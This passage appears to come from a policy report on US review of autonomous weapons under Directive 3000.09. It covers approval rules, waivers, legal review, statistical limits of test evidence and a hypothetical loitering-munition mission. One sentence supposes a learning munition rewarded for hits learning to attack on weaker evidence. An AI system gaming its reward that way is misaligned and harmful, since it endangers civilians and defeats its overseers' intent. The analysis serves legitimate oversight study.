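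A weapon exempt from senior review must still pass tests and a legal review, and officials should record why it is exempt before development and again before fielding. But the service that wants the weapon is the first to decide whether it is exempt. If the service wrongly classes a drone as semi-autonomous, senior reviewers may never consider it, because the directive does not require them to see the record.

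The directive doesn't cover some weapons, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Senior review also doesn't apply to research, so a service can build and test an autonomous prototype without an under secretary's approval. It cannot send the prototype to war without that approval, because any operational use counts as fielding under the directive.

### Who signs, and what they check

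The service, defence agency or Special Operations Command that sponsors the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Three officials must approve the weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, sign both times. The third signatory is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Any one of the three can stop the weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their decision.

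| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes attacks within limits its commander intends, or else breaks off or gets more input from an operator | No separate item |
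| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design makes failures rarer and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
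| Training and controls | No separate item | Commanders and operators have the training to understand the weapon's limits and can easily understand its controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's five principles | Use of the weapon's AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

In most rows, the officials see plans at the first review and evidence at the second, and the test methods determine how much they can learn from that evidence. Two rows have no entry for the review before fielding, and these gaps may matter more as the Pentagon buys more finished products from companies. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. A weapon that a company has already developed would seem to need only the second, so the officials would have no separate duty to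 check the risk to non-targets. The general testing rules would still cover limits on time and area, and the lawyers would presumably consider civilians.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so officials can approve a weapon that isn't perfect. This standard is similar to the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller borrow from bridge building, but the directive contains no number. The under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve a weapon, also oversees the setting of the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability that it has to meet.

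The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, also added in 2023, prepares each case for the senior officials, who still make the decision. Its job, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023), is "to essentially put the paper package together." The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. The other members represent the under secretaries for acquisition and for research and engineering, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Chiefs' staff, including its lawyers. The group also advises a service on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the review might raise, but only if the service asks.

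### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to develop a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has something to attack. An operator picks the targets while the radio link works. When jamming cuts the link, the drone's software searches for military vehicles by itself and steers the drone into the first one it finds.

The directive contains a flowchart with four questions, and a yes to any of them takes the weapon out of senior review.

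1. Does an earlier approval cover the munition, or does the army intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. It is new, and one of its modes is autonomous. The army might argue that the operator selected a group of targets before launch, namely all the enemy vehicles in the valley. But that is a general class of targets, not a discrete group.
2. Does it defend people in a base, ship, aircraft or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision? No. The army sends it out to attack, and nobody can supervise it once the link is gone.
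3. Does it defend drones or other uncrewed vehicles under supervision? No, for the same reasons.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, it has a warhead.

The army therefore needs senior review. Before development, the reviewers would have to verify that the munition will finish its attack within the intended time and area or, if it can't, will break off or get more input from its operator. It cannot get input with the link down, so it would have to break off. Engineers could build in a timer and a map boundary. The reviewers would also have to consider how the munition distinguishes an army truck from a farm truck, and what it does about ambulances.

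The principle that AI must be "governable" is harder to meet, because nobody can switch off a munition that is out of contact. The army could reply that the munition switches itself off at the boundary, but that would not stop it from attacking a school bus inside the boundary. The three officials would have to decide whether this safeguard is enough.

Under the flowchart, the army does not develop the weapon if any of the officials refuses. If they all approve, the army develops and tests the munition, then returns for the second round of approval. If the army later wants to use the munition against boats, or in a city after getting approval for open desert, it will probably need to go through both rounds again.

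Changing one feature would make the munition exempt. Suppose that after losing its link, it could only continue towards a vehicle the operator had already selected, and it broke off if it lost sight of that vehicle. It would then be semi-autonomous, so the answer to the first question would be yes. The airframe, warhead, camera and most of the software would be the same. The army would still have to test the munition and have lawyers review it, but no under secretary would have to approve it.

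One weakness of the exemption is that it depends on how the army intends the munition to work. If the engineers leave the search software in place but the army plans never to use it, the munition might still be exempt. The main barrier to autonomous use would then be the rule that theatre commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon autonomously or modify it to work that way.

Replacing the warhead with a jammer would also exempt the munition, even if it still selected target vehicles by itself. The exemptions therefore depend partly on how much harm a weapon can do, not only on who selects its targets.

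### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review of a weapon in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which come from other parts of the directive.

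One criticism of the waiver is that it is easiest to justify in wartime, when almost any new weapon is urgent. That is also when review is most useful, because officials are under the most pressure to overlook a weak test. The deputy secretary decides, and serves under a secretary who has told the department that moving too slowly is the bigger risk. In the waiver's favour, troops under attack may need a weapon within weeks, and a review has no deadline. One identifiable official also has to grant the waiver, which is better than the services quietly ignoring the rules.

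The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, but it does not limit when officials may use one. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. It must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex.

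### What is known about the reviews so far

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did.

By January 2023 the Pentagon had stopped giving even this much information. That month it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. Over the following months it gave the same answer to a reporter who repeatedly asked whether it had approved any autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It did not explain why it had become more secretive. In August 2023 a senior official said, "We have started that process", but would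 not discuss details because they were "not unclassified". Some weapon had probably entered review by then, though the official may only have meant that the new procedure was running.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* now requires the defence secretary to report every year, from December 31, 2025 until the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons. The report must list which weapons senior officials have approved, which have received waivers, which are under review and which have failed to win approval. It must be unclassified, again with an optional classified annex. As of December 6, 2026, the first report did not appear to be public, and the second was due at the end of the month.

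As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, Just Security found no reports that US forces had deployed offensive ones, but also no direct statement that they hadn't. People outside the government therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. The best evidence would be a list of the weapons it has rejected, which would be informative even if it were empty.

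### The word "appropriate"

At both stages, the reviewers must decide whether a weapon allows "appropriate" human judgment, a term the directive doesn't define. The United States said at the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. Because of it, a determined official can probably find that almost any weapon meets the standard.

Horowitz defends the wording by applying it to particular cases. One is an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft where jamming has cut off communication. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. Horowitz thinks this still involves enough human judgment, just as the use of today's radar-guided missiles does. An autonomous tank would need much closer oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet a far greater variety of situations and targets.

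He also explains that the Pentagon has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. Unguided weapons have even less, since nobody controls a bomb once it is falling. This is a fair objection to a naive reading of the phrase, though its supporters could reply that a bomb doesn't choose a new target as it falls.

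Experts also disagree about what the Pentagon's phrase requires. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets it to mean that commanders and operators must keep the ability to "understand, intervene in, and override" a weapon. Horowitz's missile would fail this test. The directive supports Horowitz, since it treats weapons with an override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. But if specialists can't agree on whether somebody must be able to stop the weapon, the word is unclear as well as flexible. The Pentagon could keep its flexible standard and still publish cases like Horowitz's, so that a service would know roughly what the reviewers will accept.

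In June 2026 a Pentagon official added to the confusion by attributing the phrase "human in the loop" to Directive 3000.09, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz says his office left it out of the directive on purpose.

### A brake or a green light

Some people see the senior review as a check on risky weapons, and CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous" in 2022. Three officials from different parts of the Pentagon review a weapon twice, and any one of them can block it each time.

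Others think the review mainly helps weapons get approved. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of the directive was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what requirements they had to meet. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, said it had required a review without explaining how to get one. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and would make such weapons easier to develop. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

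Horowitz largely agrees with these critics about how the directive works, but he approves of it. He describes the review as "a simple checklist" of requirements that any weapon should be shown to meet anyway, such as that it works and that troops can use it lawfully. He thinks the real obstacle to development was the mistaken belief of many people in the Pentagon that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons.

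The myths may help explain the 2019 statement. If officials thought that autonomous weapons were forbidden, or that approval was hopeless, they had little reason to propose any. The old directive could then have effectively limited autonomous weapons without anyone using the review. But that effect would depend on the misunderstanding and end once officials learned the rules, which the Pentagon has been explaining since 2023.

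The published text is better read as a green light, because a reliable and lawful weapon can meet every requirement. The review mainly adds senior officials' signatures to the ordinary process. The signatures have some value because they identify who accepted the risk, and officials may examine a weapon more carefully if they have to sign for it. Whether they would refuse one depends on who holds the offices and what the defence secretary wants from them.

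### The new version ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It gave the defence secretary until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Directives are normally reviewed once a decade. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the annual review is the policy's first fixed revision cycle, and argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that links sensors, commanders and weapons.

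The White House memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider AI policy, but it doesn't specify any change to the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The wider policy requires the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that its AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this would be harder for the invented munition to satisfy than anything in the 2023 directive, since nobody can monitor or correct the munition after the link fails.

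A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

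Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put some of the directive's safeguards into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months, which is a reasonable argument for the annual review.

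No new version appears to have been published as of December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, so the public doesn't know what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it, though it made both earlier versions public. By law the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

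A separate memo hints at what Hegseth might want. On September 28 he ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons, many of which probably already qualify for the defensive exemptions. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Similar rules for senior review would make it harder to refuse a request than it is now, when the three officials can simply withhold approval and take as long as they like.

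The new version will also have to deal with the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the 2023 text, Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that can submit weapons for senior review. The Pentagon wants the new command to have similar "service-like authorities", and its planners were due to discuss these with Congress by December 31, according to Vincent. If the new command gets them, it could decide which of its own weapons to send for review, even though its mission is to build unmanned systems quickly.

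## What testing and legal review can tell the people who sign

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon judge it mostly from paperwork. Test reports describe what the weapon did in trials. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The term is more common in Britain, while American weapons-safety boards use hazard analyses for much the same purpose. A weapons review is a legal examination of whether forces can use the weapon in line with the law of war.

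The safety case and the legal review both draw on the test results. An official with three favourable documents may therefore have only one piece of evidence, and a mistake in the tests can affect all three.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This includes finished drones bought abroad. The duty binds the treaty's more than 170 parties, including Britain, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not parties, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires the same of them.

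Each state chooses how to conduct its legal reviews. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish them, and no outside body checks them. Britain and Australia have published descriptions of their procedures, but governments almost never release the reviews themselves.

Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of US weapons since 1974, three years before the treaty existed. Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon normally conduct the review. They ask whether a specific rule bans this type of weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could reliably direct it at a lawful target.

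A rifle is easy to review legally because the person holding it tells soldiers from civilians. An autonomous weapon does some of that sorting in software, so a lawyer can't judge whether it is indiscriminate without test results showing how often it picks the wrong target, and in what surroundings. The law of war sets no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer must still decide whether the measured rate is low enough. The most useful outcome is probably approval for particular conditions, such as open desert with little civilian traffic. Even then, the review can't establish that a given attack is proportionate, because that depends on what the commander knows at the time.

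### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers fly the hypothetical loitering munition 300 times over a mix of military and civilian vehicles, and it never attacks the wrong one. They still wouldn't know whether it is incapable of that mistake or just hasn't made it yet.

Call the chance of a wrongful attack on each flight p. If p is the same every time and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians then look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

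(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

If a weapon completes 300 test flights without a wrongful attack, the statistical upper bound on its rate of wrongful attacks is about 1%. At that rate, 2,000 launches in a war would produce about 20 wrongful attacks. The trial results are consistent with both that number and zero.

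The 95% means that a weapon with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of completing the trials without a mistake. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 flights would complete them without a mistake 22% of the time. The 95% doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

Stronger assurance requires many more test flights. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 flights without a wrongful attack, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single wrongful attack among the original 300 flights raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Developers can run millions of trials in simulation, but those only show how the software behaves in the simulator's version of the world.

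Officials should also ask what the testers counted as a trial. If the 300 trials were decisions about single vehicles, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% per vehicle. A munition that passes 50 civilian vehicles while it searches could then have a 40% chance of attacking at least one of them on each flight. An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for one kind of vehicle. If farm trucks appeared in only 30 of the 300 trials, the results leave room for an error rate of nearly 10% on farm trucks. Simpson and Müller's worry about farmers could therefore be justified even though the weapon made no errors in the 300 trials.

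Testing is much better at exposing a bad weapon than at certifying a good one. A munition that errs on 5% of flights has about a one in five million chance of completing 300 flights without an error. Officials can therefore learn something valuable from the trials, provided that conditions in the war resemble those on the test range.

### Why the war won't resemble the test range

The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the conditions the weapon will meet. But trucks on a test range are usually intact, and the testers know where everything is. In a war, the weapon can also encounter trucks that are burning, camouflaged or loaded with a family's furniture.

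*Toward a Balanced Approach* draws on interviews with twelve specialists in AI and autonomy about such problems. Seraphin and Miles, who wrote it, work for a defence industry association's institute and want autonomous weapons to go ahead under workable rules, but they report that biases in training data can make a system misidentify targets in unusual cases. They also report that developers increasingly use synthetic data where real data is scarce. If testers build their scenes with the same tools, the tests may share the training data's blind spots.

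Trials often aren't independent, either. Three hundred flights over the same five trucks in the same valley provide an amount of evidence closer to five independent trials than to 300. Identical munitions also tend to fail in the same way, so the 20 wrongful attacks might all happen in one afternoon.

Tests also have to account for an enemy who is trying to make the weapon fail. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 random flights may occur every time after the enemy learns its cause. Soldiers who discover that a certain tarpaulin makes a tank look like a hay truck will cover as many tanks as they can with it. They might also find out how to make a bus look like a missile launcher. The Pentagon can pay people to play the enemy and look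 for such tricks, and this is worth doing. But if they find none in a month, there is no way to calculate a failure rate from that result.

The 300 flights provide evidence only about the software version that flew. After an update, engineers can reuse some of that evidence if they can show what the update affects. A new battery monitor, for example, shouldn't alter how the munition recognises trucks. But retraining a neural network on new examples can change how it classifies old ones.

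### When a changed weapon needs another review

The directive requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Testers must establish that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This is manageable if engineers retrain the software at a base, freeze it, test it and send out a new version. If the weapon keeps learning on operations, retesting is close to impossible, because each flight could produce a version that nobody has tested. The obvious solution is to turn off learning before fielding and bring the data back to the base for retraining.

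A learning system's behaviour also depends on what its developers reward. Seraphin and Miles want policy officials to help choose those rewards, because a badly chosen one can cause behaviour nobody intended. For instance, a munition rewarded for vehicles hit per flight could learn to raise its score by attacking on weaker evidence.

A new legal review is a bigger step, and Article 36 doesn't define how large a change must be to require one. Lawyers usually ask whether the change alters the weapon's intended use or expected effects. For autonomous weapons, they should also ask whether it alters what the weapon is likely to hit by mistake. For the loitering munition, the answers are roughly as follows.

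| Change | Test again? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting an equivalent battery | Only the battery and its connections | No |
| Retraining the software on the same kinds of target | Yes, including the old trials | Yes, if the pattern of mistakes changes |
| Adding boats to the targets | Yes, over water | Yes |
| Moving from open desert to a city | Yes, in city conditions | Yes |
| Letting the munition learn on operations | Yes, after each change | Yes, though lawyers would have no fixed version to review |

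It is hard to judge when retraining should reopen a legal review, because retraining happens often and the developer will usually describe it as an improvement. The overall error rate might fall from 1% to 0.8% while the error rate for ambulances doubles. A lawyer who sees only the overall rate would have no reason to reopen the review. Testers should therefore report mistakes by type of victim and object, even when the overall rate looks good.

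### A smaller test office

The services run most operational tests of their own weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation provides a second opinion, which matters because a service that badly wants a weapon is a poor judge of its faults. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office to Hegseth (2026).

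The Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1* (2026). Money for live-fire testing, which examines how much damage weapons do and how well equipment survives attack, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. A draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), released in June, would provide $127.4 million for the office, 62% less than in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon's request also includes $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million, though nearly all of the $54.6 billion is mandatory funding outside the regular annual request.

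The office had already lost most of its staff. Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, and the tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show authorised civilian positions falling from 89 to 30 by June, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. Warren's letter gives a starting figure of 126, citing the same audit. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year, as some finished testing and others merged or ended.

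Some of the losses matter particularly for autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff told GAO about gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare. Jamming, a form of electronic warfare, is a main reason for wanting autonomy. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

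Cheap drones and other small munitions can kill the wrong people, but their programmes may also cost too little to require review by the Pentagon's operational test office. By law, the office must approve test plans and report results for programmes that exceed $525 million in research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion in procurement, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025).

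Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He expected them to save more than $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November. His position is coherent, since troops waiting for a weapon are also in danger. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. The Pentagon's budget would raise spending on a central programme for test investment from $807.5 million to $1.15 billion, so total testing might not fall much.

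But an undetected problem is hard to confirm, and harder still with fewer people looking. The signing officials will probably still receive plenty of test data, but they will have less help from people who understand it and don't work for the service that wants the weapon. Meanwhile, Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the shrunken office the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

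The public can no longer see most of the test results. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is reasonable, but it is a better reason to withhold sensitive details than to remove whole reports, some of which had been public for years.

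### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of September 28 applies the same preference for speed to the approval of counter-drone weapons. Its best argument is that slow approval leaves troops exposed. If a base waits eight months for permission to use a jammer that another service has already tested, the delay protects nobody except perhaps the officials who would have to sign. More unauthorised drones have recently been appearing over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A spokesman for the counter-drone task force said it wouldn't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

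Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, because a comparison that includes the harm from using a weapon but ignores the harm from not having it will favour waiting too often.

Reusing earlier work can also give officials better evidence. If two services each run 300 clean trials of the same weapon in the same role, pooling all 600 lowers the bound from 1% to 0.5%. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, which should make pooling easier. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. These conditions are also about right for deciding when to pool results, though a lot depends on who decides which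 changes are material.

The memo's broader rule on reuse is riskier. It requires approvers to speed up decisions by using what another service or agency has already cleared, which ExecutiveGov reports can be a single component or test result. Approval of one component doesn't cover the whole weapon, and a camera that performed well on a ship in the Pacific may do worse beside a busy civilian airport.

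Lawyers get 10 days once they have the necessary information. That seems enough for a simple jammer, and probably for a familiar gun with a new mount. For a weapon that picks out aircraft by itself, the lawyers depend on test data, and they may need most of the 10 days to discover what is missing. They could then say that the 10 days haven't begun, because they don't yet have the necessary information. But under the corrected version of the memo, dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. Those rules will probably make lawyers reluctant to ask for another month of trials, even though the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

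Approvers must grant interim or conditional permission when testing supports the conclusion that the risk is "low or manageable". A system that passes thirty trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. That rate may be manageable for a jammer in the desert, but not for a gun near an airport.

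## The limits commanders set on a weapon in use

Even after officials in Washington clear a drone to attack military vehicles in open country, a commander in the field has to decide which vehicles it may attack, in which valley and until when. A gun crew can settle much of this as they go, because they see the target and can hold fire, but a weapon that chooses its own targets needs its limits before launch, in a form that its software can apply. A senior special operations officer has urged troops to make sure that AI uses force only where people intend it to, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

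### Five limits

The commander first limits the types of target a weapon may attack. Its software can often recognise far more types than the commander wants to attack on a given day. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. A commander who wants it to hit only tanks must be able to switch off every other target type.

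The commander should confine the weapon to an area recently checked for civilians, for a period short enough that the check is still valid when the weapon attacks. A cap on the number of attacks matters because identical munitions tend to make identical mistakes. The commander also sets conditions for stopping, such as a civilian vehicle close to the target. The ICRC has recommended limits on much the same things since 2021.

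A commander can roughly estimate how much the limits on duration and number reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose the hypothetical loitering munition wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines, which is about the highest rate still plausible after 300 trials without an error. If a civilian vehicle passes every two minutes, the munition examines five in a ten-minute search, and the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In a forty-minute search it examines 20, and the chance rises to about 18%.

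Four munitions searching for ten minutes also make 20 examinations between them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is again 18%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance may stay closer to 5%, but all four could then attack the same convoy.

### An invented mission order

Suppose enemy tanks are coming south down a valley towards a river, where army engineers need another hour to finish a bridge. People still live in a village at the valley's southern end. A brigade commander sends a battalion this order:

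1. Purpose: delay the tanks until the engineers finish, at about 15:00.
2. Targets: tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles. Do not attack trucks, cars or people on foot.
3. Area: the valley floor, 6 km long and 2 km wide, except for anywhere within 1 km of the village.
4. Time: launch from 14:00. Every munition must have attacked or disarmed itself by 14:40.
5. Number: launch no more than four munitions. Each can attack once.
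6. Lost link: while the link works, the operator approves every target. If it fails, a munition may search and attack by itself for ten minutes, in the northern half of the area only. It must then fly into the disused quarry and disarm.
7. Stopping: break off if a civilian vehicle or anyone on foot is within 200 metres of the target, or if the munition loses track of its own position.
8. Checks: before each launch, confirm from live video that the northern half has no civilian traffic.
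9. Reports: tell brigade headquarters at once about a lost link, civilians in the area or a suspected mistake.

The order should also name who can loosen each limit, in case the battalion needs to change one quickly.

| Limit | What could go wrong if someone widens it | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | The munition attacks things that testers never showed it could recognise | Theatre commander, within what the Pentagon approved |
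| Area | It attacks where nobody has looked for civilians | Division commander |
| Duration | People move into the area after the check | Brigade commander, after a new check |
| Number of attacks | One fault causes several wrongful attacks | Brigade commander |
| Stopping conditions | It attacks despite signs of civilians | Theatre commander, with legal advice |

Directive 3000.09 doesn't assign these powers to particular ranks below the theatre commander, so the right-hand column is invented too. It follows the principle that changes affecting who might die should go to a more senior officer than changes affecting how long the munition flies. Anyone, including the operator, may tighten a limit or stop an attack. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour, in which commanders set a mission's parameters and ethical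 boundaries and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system.

### The link fails and civilians arrive

At 14:05 the crew checks the video and launches two munitions. Four minutes later the operator approves a tank, and one munition destroys it. At 14:12 jamming cuts the link to the other, which may now search by itself until 14:22.

The battalion commander has two munitions left, and the order does not settle whether to launch them. The brigade commander wrote the lost-link rule for munitions already in flight, but one launched into the jamming would be autonomous from the start. The battalion commander should treat a launch as widening the order and ask the brigade commander first.

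At 14:16 soldiers at an observation post see a line of cars and tractors leave the village and drive north. The vehicles will reach the northern half of the area in about three minutes. If the link still worked, the operator would now have to call off any attack that endangered them. Without it, the battalion commander can hold back the other munitions, try to warn the drivers, or send up a relay drone that might restore contact.

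At 14:20 the munition finds an enemy armoured vehicle 120 metres from the convoy. If its software recognises the cars as civilian, it breaks off, as the order requires. But the nearest vehicle might be a tractor pulling a family in a trailer covered by a tarpaulin, and if the software doesn't recognise it as civilian, the munition attacks.

The stopping condition therefore protects only the civilians whom the software can recognise. The time limit works regardless of what the software recognises. The area limit is less dependable than the time limit because it depends on the munition locating itself accurately, and an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation too.

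On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally struck an oil facility in Latvia, and Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed one theory that the drones may have been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If so, they hit the type of target they were meant to hit, but in the wrong country.

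The brigade commander's mistake was setting a ten-minute limit. A car can get from the village to the northern half in about three minutes, so a check for traffic is reliable for only about that long. With a three-minute limit, the munition would have headed for the quarry at 14:15, before the convoy set out. It would probably also have destroyed fewer tanks, and the brigade commander might reasonably have worried about the engineers. But the convoy was foreseeable, because people lived at the end of the road.

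### Control before the trigger

The operator did very little to cause the 14:20 attack. Engineers decided what the software would recognise, testers measured its mistakes, senior officials approved it, intelligence staff chose the valley, and a brigade commander picked the number ten. Merel Ekelhof, who researches military targeting, argues that human control generally works this way. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises her finding that people exercise control across a whole targeting cycle, not only at the trigger.

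This is also true of older weapons. A pilot who drops a bomb on a set of coordinates may never see the building, and relies on analysts, lawyers and planners to have established what it is. Anyone who looks only at the pilot will conclude that there was hardly any human control, even if twenty people checked the target. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people have the least control over an autonomous weapon while it is in use, and more during testing, research and the political decision to build it.

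Ekelhof's point is a good reason for senior leaders to pay attention to the early stages, where they do most of their work, but it doesn't show that the control was sufficient. Everyone in the chain had finished their part before the convoy left the village, so none of them had considered those particular people. Spreading control over many stages works only if someone remains responsible for whatever changes after the last stage, or if the limits keep those changes small.

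### Three standards for "enough"

The American standard of appropriate levels of human judgment requires people to use judgment about how, when, where and why to attack, and the order contains decisions on all four. Horowitz accepts a missile that nobody can overrule after launch, so he could accept the ten minutes without contradicting himself, though he might want tighter limits near a village. The Lieber Institute's reading requires that people be able to override the weapon, and the order fails that test at 14:12.

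Supporters of meaningful human control also disagree about what it requires. The standard philosophical account comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. As Nayak and colleagues summarise it, the system must track the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to a human who understood its capabilities.

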